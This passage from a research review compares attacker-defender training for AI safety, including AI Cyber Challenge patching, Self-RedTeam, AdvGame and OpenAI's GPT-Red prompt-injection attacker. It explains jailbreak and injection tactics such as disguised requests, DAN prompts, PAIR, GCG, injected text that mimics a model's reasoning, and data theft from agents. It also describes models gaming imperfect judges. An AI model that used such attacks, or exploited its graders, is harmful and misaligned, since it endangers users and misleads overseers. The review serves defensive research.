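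A system could earn up to 2 points for demonstrating a flaw, by submitting an input that made the program fail, and up to 6 for repairing it. In the semifinal, a team had to demonstrate a flaw itself before it could score for a repair. According to *SoK*, a study of the contest by organisers and members of several teams (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), this disadvantaged systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. The organisers dropped the rule for the final and tested every repair against all the teams' demonstrations.

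Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), an account by the team that came second, points out that teams could use their own demonstrations of bugs to defeat rivals' repairs. A repair therefore had to survive attacks its author might never have seen.

Three of the seven systems tried to repair some flaws they had not managed to demonstrate, but as a precaution they limited the number of these repairs and submitted them late. Two of the three, from the teams Theori and Fuzzing Brain, got only 31.7 and 23.3 per cent of their repairs right, while most teams exceeded 75 per cent. However, Zhang, Park and colleagues trace this to bursts of bad submissions on one or two programs, probably because the systems submitted many repairs without removing duplicates. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether demonstrating a flaw helps a system repair it.

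Teams also earned points for linking a repair to the evidence for the flaw. Of the 95 submissions whose evidence included a demonstration of the flaw, 89 were correct, compared with one of the three whose only evidence was a warning from a code-scanning tool. Most of the errors came from faulty repairs, not mistaken links. These results fit the idea that demonstrations help, but three submissions are far too few to establish it, and flaws that are easy to demonstrate may also be easy to repair.

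One program contained the same mistake in five places. Three systems repaired instances of it that they had not demonstrated, although two of them needed a demonstration of some flaw before they could start writing a repair. Once they had recognised the pattern, they could fix it elsewhere in the program.

The systems did worst when a demonstration gave little information. Some flaws made a program run forever or crashed the software underneath it, so the failure report barely indicated where the fault was. Most systems failed to repair these flaws. This suggests that demonstrations help largely by showing where to look, but Zhang, Park and colleagues did not measure their value directly by rerunning the systems without them.

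### Supplying a finished attack

In a later experiment, Le, Shi and Xing (2026, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*) had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 repair the same flaws with and without a finished attack. The agent had a description of the flaw in both cases.

They checked whether each repair blocked the attack and whether the repaired program passed tests its developers had written when they fixed the flaw themselves. Those tests also cover related inputs, so a repair that blocks only that one attack can fail them.

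| Flaws | Attack supplied? | Attack blocked | Developers' tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 in programs written in Go | No | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| 62 in programs written in Go | Yes | 95.2% | 48.4% |
| 25 in programs written in C or C++ | No | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| 25 in programs written in C or C++ | Yes | 92.0% | 36.0% |

For the Go programs, the attack was a short piece of readable code that showed which function failed and how. For the C and C++ programs, it was usually a data file that a reader could learn little from, and the description already included a crash report with the location. The attack seems to have helped only when it gave the agent new information.

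Even in Go, the agent improved mostly at blocking the specific attack it had received. It blocked 16 more attacks than before, but only four more of its repairs passed the developers' tests. With one run per flaw, that increase of four could be due to chance. Tensor Trust players who repaired their defences after a break-in also improved most against exact repeats of the attack.

### Repairs in the wrong place

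An attack shows where a program fails, which may be far from the mistake that caused the failure. In mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, one part of the program arranged some data wrongly and another part crashed when it read that data. An agent added a check where the crash happened. This blocked the supplied attack, but similar commands still crashed mruby, and others could silently produce wrong results.

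Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchBench* that such misplaced repairs were common. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, known flaws, each with an attack and a crash report. In 92 cases, the developers had repaired a part of the program that the crash report did not mention. The agent still changed a part named in the report in 64 per cent of those cases.

They then built 213 harder tasks in which the code that needed repair never appeared in the crash report. They tested each repair on variations of the original attack and checked that the program still handled ordinary input correctly.

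| Agent | Blocked the original attack | Blocked the variations too | Also kept the program working correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, winner of the AI Cyber Challenge, with both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |

Shen and colleagues chose flaws likely to mislead agents, so these scores are probably lower than they would be on typical flaws. Every agent also had the attack, so we can't tell from the results whether agents would have looked in better places without it. But the results are a reason to distrust high repair scores based on a single attack. BountyBench tested each repair against a single attack and checked that the system still worked, so some of its successful patches may have been shallow too.

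The agents concentrated on the one failure in front of them, and an agent that had carried out the attack might do the same. Shostack similarly worries that people who think like attackers will focus on the wrong threats.

### Agents that write their own attacks

Shi and colleagues' full test comes closest to showing whether making an attack helps an agent repair the flaw. GPT-5.4 triggered a flaw in 67.9 per cent of tasks and repaired it in 65.9 per cent, or about 97 per cent of the flaws it had triggered. When it was given somebody else's attack in the repair test, it repaired 87.1 per cent. The newer Claude and Gemini models also repaired a larger share of the flaws they had triggered themselves, by about 9 to 11 percentage points.

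The most likely explanation is that these flaws were easier. An agent in the full test could choose any flaw it found, whereas in the repair test it had to repair the one the researchers supplied. Only about a third of GPT-5.4's successful repairs in the full test also blocked the researchers' attack, so it had often found a different flaw. The older models were not consistently better at repairing flaws they had found themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, repaired only about 59 per cent of the flaws it had triggered, compared with 77 per cent of those it was given, perhaps because it had used much of its budget to find flaws.

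Researchers could test whether writing an attack helps an agent repair a flaw more than being given the attack does. They would give two copies of an agent the same flaws and the same total time. One copy would write its own attack before repairing each flaw, while the other would receive the first copy's attack and spend the time saved on the repair. If the first copy's repairs stood up better to attacks neither copy had seen, something about carrying out the attack would have helped. The benefit might last only for that task, because an agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works. Lasting improvement would require training the agent on both attacking and repairing.

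## One language model trained as attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam trains a single language model to attack and defend by having it play against itself. The model writes a request designed to draw out a harmful answer, then answers it, and training on both tasks changes the same weights. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that the resulting models resist attacks better than models trained only to defend. But the two sets of models also practised on different requests, and another system has produced stronger defenders that never write an attack.

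### How the model plays both roles

Each round begins with a request from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. As the attacker, the model rewrites the request, disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, it sees only the rewritten version and answers it. In both roles, the model can reason before writing its final text, but it never sees the reasoning it produced in the other role.

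A separate model called WildGuard judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns points for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker loses as many points as the defender gains this way. The harmless requests are there to stop the model from winning as defender by refusing everything.

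Reinforcement learning then updates the model's weights. If an attack succeeds, the update makes the model more likely to write similar attacks and less likely to give answers like the one the attack drew. Liu and colleagues compare each score only with other scores from the same role, which they found critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

The researchers trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a copy of that Llama model modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Training lasted 200 steps and drew on 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of the requests, and the rest went to the defender unchanged.

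### What the equilibrium result promises

The game has this objective:

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(y_A, y_D)]

Here π_A and π_D are the policies of the attacker and the defender, which give the probability that each writes any given text. The attacker's request is y_A, and the defender's answer is y_D. The reward r is the judge's score, which is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. E stands for the average over many exchanges. The defender tries to maximize the average reward and the attacker tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum.

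A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of this game the defender answers every request safely. If it answered some request unsafely, the attacker could send that request every time and bring the defender's average score down to −1. Since the attacker cannot improve on its equilibrium policy, the average at equilibrium would already have to be −1. But the defender could then score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

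The proof assumes that the judge is always right, that the attacker can send any request, and that the defender always gives the same answer to the same request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the proof then guarantees only that the average score on each request is at least 0. A defender that answered a request unsafely one time in ten, and scored 0.5 the other nine times, would average 0.35 on it.

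Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. Their attacker only rewrites requests from a list, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender also share weights, so any update can change both, whereas an equilibrium is defined by what happens when one player changes alone.

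The training rewards also include points for laying out the reasoning correctly and, for the attacker, for preserving the original intent of the request. Liu and colleagues interpret these extra terms as limits on the policies each player may use, and say that the proof then applies unchanged. But one of these limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything defender that the proof depends on. To repair the proof, they would have to assume that some permitted defender can already handle every harmful request safely.

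*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with Self-RedTeam, identifies a different limit. It proves that when a game rewards only safety, refusing everything is an optimal strategy for the defender. Even a perfect equilibrium in such a game would therefore not show that the model was useful.

The trained models fell far short of the theorem's guarantee. The largest Qwen model still gave harmful answers to 37.2 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, down from 74.2 per cent before training.

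### Where the 17.33 per cent comes from

Liu and colleagues report that self-play gave the largest Qwen model "an additional 17.33% improvement in safety robustness" over training it only to defend. The figure matches the average relative change across eleven measures, so it does not mean that 17 more attacks in every 100 failed. Nine of the measures concern harmful requests, and two concern the model's willingness to answer harmless ones.

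Averaging relative changes gives great weight to changes in very small rates. On one set of plain harmful requests, attack success fell from 0.3 per cent to zero. That counts as a 100 per cent improvement and makes up more than half of the combined improvement across all eleven measures. The average over the other ten is about 9 per cent.

The same calculation gives very different results for the other models. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the attack success rate after defender-only training and the second is the rate after self-play.

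| Starting model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Average relative gain, eleven measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 65.5%, 53.9% | 19.3%, 17.8% | 32.8%, 33.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.6%, 48.9% | 15.9%, 16.1% | 21.4%, 22.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.5%, 37.2% | 8.4%, 6.4% | 10.4%, 10.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 25.9%, 21.4% | 13.7%, 14.4% | 23.0%, 23.9% | −0.5% |
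| Llama 3.1 without refusals | 43.2%, 24.0% | 26.0%, 22.1% | 45.2%, 39.6% | 13.8% |

All three tests use attacks held out of training. The HarmBench set contains 1,500 attacks, most generated against other models. DAN collects prompts that tell a model to play a character with no rules. WildJailbreak's test requests are disguised, whereas training started only from its plain requests.

Self-play beat defender-only training for every model on WildJailbreak and on the disguised requests in WildGuardTest. Results on HarmBench were mixed, and four of the five models did slightly worse with self-play on DAN. Self-play therefore helped against some kinds of disguised request, but not reliably against other attacks.

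Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attack methods. In one, PAIR, an attacking model revises its request after each answer. PAIR's success rate against the largest Qwen model fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent after self-play. A method that spreads an attack over several turns of conversation succeeded on 33 of 50 harmful tasks after training, down from 38. Because these tests compare the trained models only with the originals, they show that the training helped, but not that self-play helped more than defence practice alone would have.

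### The cost in general usefulness

The largest Qwen model did not get worse at ordinary conversation when Liu and colleagues also trained it, during the game, on 30,000 examples of its own ordinary answers. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, rose from 36.9 to 38.1. Without those examples, the score fell to 21.0.

The extra examples also reduced the safety gain from self-play. Without them, self-play cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 27.2 per cent, compared with 51.4 per cent for defender-only training. With them, the rates were 37.2 and 50.5 per cent.

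Other abilities changed unevenly. The largest Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 78.9 per cent. Its score on a test of following exact instructions, such as length limits, fell from 80.4 to 74.3 per cent. Defender-only training with the same extra examples lowered that score almost as much, to 74.6 per cent, so playing both roles was probably not the cause. Llama declined more in conversation, from 24.7 to 21.4 on AlpacaEval 2, but defender-only training also lowered its score by about two points.

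Private reasoning mattered far more for Llama than for Qwen. When Liu and colleagues removed it, along with the extra examples, Llama answered only 52.8 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests. The success rate of attacks using the harmful requests fell to 2.4 per cent, partly because Llama refused so many requests.

### Attack practice, a changing opponent or harder data

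The models that practised attacking defended somewhat better on disguised requests, but attack practice was not the only difference between the groups. According to the paper's appendix, the defender-only models had no attacker to rewrite their requests, so they apparently practised only on plain ones, while the self-play models also practised on disguised ones. WildJailbreak contains ready-made disguised requests, but Liu and colleagues kept those for testing. A defender trained on a fixed set of disguised requests might have done as well as the self-play models.

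Self-play also used 50 per cent more training examples and, without the extra conversation data, took 44 to 48 per cent longer. Since the attacker rewrote half of the requests, the additional examples are probably the attacker's turns.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model only to attack, against a defender that never changed. Its attacks became repetitive. GPT-4o classified 86.3 per cent of a sample of about 250 as relying mainly on one tactic, embedding the request in a detailed story or setting. The self-play model's most common tactic accounted for 29.8 per cent of its attacks. A defender that learns to block one tactic apparently pushes the attacker towards others. This is good evidence that a changing opponent makes attacks more varied, but it does not show that the attacker needs to share the defender's weights.

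The attack-only model could have provided the most direct test of transfer, but the paper's comparison tables include no defence scores for it. If attacking teaches a model to defend, that model should have become a better defender without practising defence.

AdvGame, a system from Meta, comes closer to separating the explanations. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained the attacker and the defender as two models with separate weights. They also trained one defender against an attacker that learned the required output format but never learned to attack better. The table shows attack success rates for the Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

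| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Trained against the fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Trained against an improving attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Training against the fixed attacker achieved 82 to 99 per cent of the total reduction in attack success, depending on the test. That attacker still wrote new versions of the requests throughout, so the defender trained on plenty of varied requests. Letting the attacker improve helped further, roughly halving attack success on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues give only one score for each setup, so the 0.4-point gap on HarmBench could easily be chance.

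Both of these defenders became much more robust by answering attacks that another model had written, without ever writing attacks themselves. This supports Shostack's position that defenders need information about attacks but do not have to carry them out, although a model that practises on thousands of attacks gets more than it would from a written report.

### Should the two roles share weights?

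Liu and colleagues say they use one model because it needs less computer memory and because an attacker that starts out identical to the defender can expose the defender's blind spots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use one model for both roles in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, and similarly argue that separating the roles makes it harder to find weaknesses specific to the model.

However, a separate attacker can also start as a copy of the defender, as in the Qwen experiments with AdvGame. It then learns from that defender's failures. A shared model might also have the same blind spots in both roles, which may also have been a problem for the builders and breakers in the Maryland contests.

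The argument against using one model for both roles is that the roles can interfere with each other. Paulus and colleagues warn, for example, that the attacker might start refusing to write attacks. This happened with Llama, which refused 25.3 per cent of the time as the attacker, while the Qwen models refused at most 0.11 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues attribute these refusals to the original Llama model, which is known for refusing too much. That explanation fits less well for the copy without refusals. Before training, it responded safely to only 1.4 per cent of the toxic requests in one test, yet after training it refused 7.2 per cent of the time as an attacker. Learning to refuse as a defender probably made it more likely to refuse as an attacker too. If so, practice at defending made the model worse at attacking.

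La Malfa and colleagues gave each role its own small set of adjustable weights, added to a shared model whose other weights stayed fixed. This keeps much of the memory saving of using one model, and an update for one role no longer changes the other.

A shared model could also be misused. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since disguising a harmful request is a different task from answering one. But a company that released a shared model would also release the attacker. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards, including a classifier that monitors requests and answers.

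### What the comparisons found

Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam and AdvGame on the Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using the same judge for both. They also tested a version of AdvGame closer to Self-RedTeam, in which the judge scores each answer separately. The table gives attack success rates. GCG, in the last column, is an adaptive method that uses the model's weights to search for strings of characters that make it comply.

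| Defender | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 31.6% | 69.6% | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 16.8% | 41.1% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame, closer version | Separate | 14.9% | 22.3% | 15.0% | 32.9% |
| AdvGame, full system | Separate | 4.7% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's separate defenders did better against attacks written in ordinary language, the kind AdvGame targeted. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG. It also did better on HarmBench's undisguised harmful requests, which succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time against Self-RedTeam and 8.4 per cent against the closer version of AdvGame.

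Even the closer version of AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in more than using separate weights for attacker and defender. Its game is not zero-sum, and its judge is a larger model. Paulus and colleagues also allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 processors, whereas Liu and colleagues typically used four processors for two to four hours. Attack success on HarmBench was 14.9 per cent for one version of AdvGame and 4.7 per cent for the other. Both versions use separate weights, so other changes made that large difference.

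A Microsoft team also trained separate models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time against the team's 7-billion-weight Qwen defender and 41.1 per cent against Self-RedTeam. But the team took the Self-RedTeam figure from Paulus and colleagues, who had used a different judge. The two teams' scores for the same untrained model were 85.9 and 69.6 per cent, a larger gap than the one between the two defenders.

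The copied figures also make Self-RedTeam look less useful than it was. In the original tests by Paulus and colleagues, the untrained model answered 82.4 per cent of a set of harmless requests and Self-RedTeam answered 82.8 per cent, so the training had not reduced that share. The Microsoft team's table also gives 82.8 per cent for Self-RedTeam, but it gives 95.6 per cent for the untrained model.

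The Microsoft study gives better evidence on how the attacker's strength affects the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same defender against two attackers, one with 7 billion weights and one with 14 billion. Training against the larger attacker reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks further, to 21.2 per cent, but the defender also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests (88.8 per cent instead of 95.6). Researchers can pair a defender with a larger attacker only if the two are separate models.

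The two teams that gave the attacker and defender separate weights got different results with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Paulus and colleagues found it unstable, while Bullwinkel and colleagues got stable results by adding several controls. The second team's attacker still settled into a narrow set of tactics, so using separate weights does not guarantee varied attacks.

Wang and colleagues, who used shared weights, report some of the lowest attack success rates. PAIR succeeded against their 7-billion-weight Qwen defender 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.1 per cent against a defender trained with MART, an earlier method that uses a separate attacker. But their system also stores past failures and trains on them again, which could account for the difference. Their results are not comparable with AdvGame's, because PAIR succeeded against the untrained model 80.4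 per cent of the time in their tests and 45.0 per cent in AdvGame's. Their reward gives refusals the maximum score, and all their training goals were harmful, so the reward does not discourage the model from refusing harmless requests.

None of these studies isolates the effect of sharing weights between roles. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the attacker, defender and judge as three separate models and describes using a single shared model as an open question. OpenAI also chose separate models for GPT-Red. To measure the effect of sharing weights, researchers could train the same starting model twice, once with shared weights and once as two separate copies, while keeping the rewards, requests and amount of practice in each role the same.

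### How a judge's errors mislead both roles

In a zero-sum game, a single mistake by the judge gives both roles the wrong reward. If the judge labels a harmful answer harmless, the defender gains points for a dangerous answer and the attacker loses points for an attack that worked. The model becomes more likely to repeat the answer and less likely to repeat the attack that exposed it. If the judge instead labels a harmless answer harmful, the attacker learns to write requests that the judge mislabels, and the defender learns to avoid a good answer.

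Self-RedTeam's rule about preserving intent can make this worse. To stop the attacker from changing the subject when it rewrites a harmful request, the rule takes away points if the judge, WildGuard, no longer classifies the request as harmful. This also penalises any disguise good enough to get past WildGuard. The defender then gains points for answering instead of refusing, because WildGuard classifies the request as harmless. Training therefore steers the attacker towards attacks that WildGuard can recognise, and the defender gets little practice against the rest. Go programs trained by self-play have likewise lost to strategies that their practice opponents did not use.

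Liu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on WildGuard. They trained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. That model did better than the WildGuard-trained version on eight of eleven measures, even though WildGuard still scored some of the tests. Other judges also scored the adaptive attacks, and attack success still fell. These checks make it unlikely that the model merely learned WildGuard's quirks, but they cannot rule out mistakes that all the judges make.

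AdvGame's rewards can rise while its defender gets worse. Its judge normally compares two answers and picks the better one. When Paulus and colleagues had it score each answer separately, the attacker and the defender both earned higher rewards, which is possible because AdvGame is not zero-sum. But attack success against the resulting defender rose from 4.7 to 14.1 per cent on HarmBench and from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent on WildJailbreak, and the defender also did worse on a test of general usefulness. A smaller judge produced higher rewards too, which Paulus and colleagues read as a sign that the models were exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

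If the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. To avoid this, AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender gives a real answer to a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues added fixed rules to catch tricks that their judge might miss. Their attacker often wrote harmful material instead of a request for it, so the attacker got no points for text laid out like an answer, with headings or numbered lists. The defender got no points if it replied to an English request largely in a non-Latin alphabet. Researchers can write such rules only for tricks they have noticed or foreseen, and keeping up becomes harder as the attacker finds new ones.

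## OpenAI's GPT-Red: separate attackers and defenders trained together

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a language model that it trained to attack while a collection of other models trained to resist. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call this self-play in *GPT-Red*, although the models never switch roles. Each model has its own weights, unlike in Self-RedTeam, where the attacker and defender share them. In a small experiment, a defender trained alongside a learning attacker became more robust than defenders trained against fixed attackers. That defender never practised attacking, which suggests that defenders mainly need a good supply of attacks. However, the paper does not compare this arrangement with training one model in both roles.

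GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection. It makes both direct attacks, sent by the user as in the SaTML contest, and indirect attacks, contained in an email, web page or file that an agent reads.

### How the training works

Each round starts with a scenario, such as an agent searching a user's files to answer a question. The training software picks which defender to use, where the attacker may insert text, and what the attacker should try to do, such as get simulated private data sent to an outsider.

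GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the chosen defender, looks at the response and revises. It can do this many times, but only its final submission counts. The software checks whether that submission follows the rules and gives GPT-Red no reward if it doesn't. If it does, the software inserts the attack into the scenario and lets the defender continue working. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

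The game is usually not zero-sum, because the defender also has to finish its task. If it ignores the attack but fails the task, neither side gets a full reward. The exception is direct injection, where a program can check whether the defender broke its instructions, and the two rewards are often exact opposites.

OpenAI's researchers wrote the threat model for every scenario. For example, the attacker could change one tool's reply or a few unprotected files, but not the user's standing instructions. Neither side had to work out what needed protecting or which attacks mattered most. The defenders learned to withstand attacks within these set limits, so their results provide little evidence about whether practicing attacks would improve a threat model.

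The scoring also had loopholes. In the direct scenarios, attackers often won by finding requests where the defender's instructions were ambiguous, so a reasonable reply counted as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, describes improved grading meant to remove such cases.

### Attackers that learn and attackers that do not

Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers in a smaller experiment on direct injection, with a small GPT-5 model as the defender. The first was frozen, meaning its weights never changed, and wrote attacks without seeing the defender's responses. The second was also frozen but could try its attacks on the defender and revise them. The third could do this too, and trained alongside the defender.

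The defender that faced the third attacker improved fastest and ended with the highest average resistance to held-out attacks. Wallace and colleagues plot these results but do not state the size of the gap or how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

The held-out attacks may have favoured the defender that had practised against a trained attacker. They seem to come from the six tests that OpenAI later used on GPT-5.6. Five of those consist largely of attacks from OpenAI's own trained attackers, which would probably be more familiar to that defender than to one that had practised against a frozen model. The sixth is a set of human-written attacks from Tensor Trust.

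The result also has a second explanation. The frozen attackers had received no attack training, so the third attacker was better at attacking and also changed as the defender changed. OpenAI could have separated these effects by fully training an attacker, freezing it, and setting it against a new defender. In AdvGame's experiments, a defender trained against an attacker that never improved still achieved most of the gain, which suggests that a changing opponent may matter less than expected.

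Seeing the defender's responses helps an attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen attacker model the same number of tries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each response. It broke more scenarios with the sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

Training alongside a changing defender also seems to have produced better attackers. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against a fixed defender, the attackers learned mainly to beat that defender, did worse against others, and more often settled into one style of attack. The paper gives no data for this result, but Liu and colleagues saw similar repetition in the model they trained only to attack. In the self-play run, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to block a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker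 did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker had not simply forgotten its old methods while learning new ones.

The attacker therefore improved because its opponent was learning to defend, without learning to defend itself.

### Why the variety of opponents matters

OpenAI had already tried to make automated attackers less repetitive. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that earlier automated attackers were usually either varied or effective, but rarely both. Their method first generated a varied list of goals for the attacker.

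GPT-Red's attacks vary because it trains against different defenders as well as with different goals. In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as would be expected from reinforcement learning. If one tactic beats the only defender nine times in ten, the attacker gains little by looking for another. If a second defender is added that always blocks this tactic, the tactic is useless in half the rounds, and the attacker does best by finding out which defender it faces and choosing its attack accordingly.

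Wallace and colleagues tested whether this happened by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders. They took the attacks that had succeeded against one defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

All nine defenders were frozen during that run, so a varied set of opponents can make attacks more varied even when none of the opponents is learning. Using varied opponents and letting them learn are therefore separate features of GPT-Red's training. The experiment measured only the attacks. Wallace and colleagues do not report whether a defender trained on these varied attacks became more robust than one trained on narrower ones, though it would be surprising if it did not.

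The opponents also seem to have been OpenAI's own models, which probably share much of their training data and some of their weaknesses. If one attack beats all of them, training no longer pushes GPT-Red to find others. GPT-Red also can't practice exploiting a weakness that none of them has.

### Tests on unfamiliar scenarios and defenders

OpenAI trained the full version of GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a commercial model. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest published safety training run.

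OpenAI then tested the attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1. The scenarios came from a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection and differed from those in GPT-Red's training. *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that the attacker succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and human contestants in 13 per cent.

Attack training accounts for only part of that lead. GPT-5.5, which had no such special training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could try its attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that this does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would miss.

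In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten unfamiliar scenarios, with three runs per attacker. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three assigned goals against a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

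Attacks collected during GPT-Red's training also worked on older models it had not trained against, in some cases nearly twice as often as on the newer ones. The attacks therefore worked beyond the practice opponents, but because the older models were less robust, this result does not show how well the attacks would work against a strong model from another company.

### What changed in OpenAI's released models

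After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) released to the public in July 2026. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a finished attacker, unlike the models in the small experiment, which developed together.

Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement. This discrepancy affects how to interpret the company's scores on two older, fixed sets of indirect attacks, where a perfect score is 1.

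| Model | Attacks through connected services | Attacks through search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The largest improvement on the first set came with GPT-5.2. If the date in the announcement is correct, GPT-Red's predecessors did not contribute to that improvement. Most of the improvement on the second set came later. Each new model also differed from the last in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so we cannot tell from the scores how much GPT-Red contributed.

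The largest change was in resistance to a class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, in which the inserted text imitates the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. So large a change in one newly discovered class would be hard to explain without the training on GPT-Red's attacks, though this is also the kind of attack that the training covered best.

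To see how far the resistance extended, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held one set of tasks from each area of use out of training, and everything to do with coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89 per cent in the best case. These are good results, because OpenAI had selected the attacks for difficulty, but many attacks still worked.

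GPT-5.6 also blocked every human-written attack from the 2025 contest, although the scoring wrongly counted one as a success. This result is less impressive, because the contestants had written those attacks against older models and could not adapt them.

GPT-Red can adapt, which makes it a stricter test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates that OpenAI added to its safety report in August. GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time. Its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna.

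Those rates are for single attempts, so they cannot be compared directly with the 84 per cent of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1. If each attempt had an independent 3.77 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed is about 44 per cent (1 − 0.9623¹⁵). Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others and an attacker learns from its failures, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

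The training did not clearly help against jailbreaks, which try to get a model to give harmful help. GPT-Red had practised less on these attacks, and Sol was about as easy to jailbreak as the models before it. OpenAI was still revising the jailbreak test and treats the result as provisional. The result fits the idea that defenders improve mainly against the attacks they have practised on, as Tensor Trust players did.

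GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did become better at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refused more often on a fixed set of attacks, half of them from an attacker not used to generate training data. It also reports better results against adaptive attackers, which were kept out of training too. OpenAI had extended the GPT-Red approach for this model but had also introduced new training methods, so the cause of the improvement is again uncertain.

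Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, compared with 96.23 per cent for Sol, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. The security company Gray Swan, working with OpenAI, found a smaller improvement using 1,810 attacks from its own contests. It estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol, a factor of about three. The two tests measure different things, and Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, which may have contributed to the improvement. Still, a model would probably improve most against the attacker its developer trains it with.

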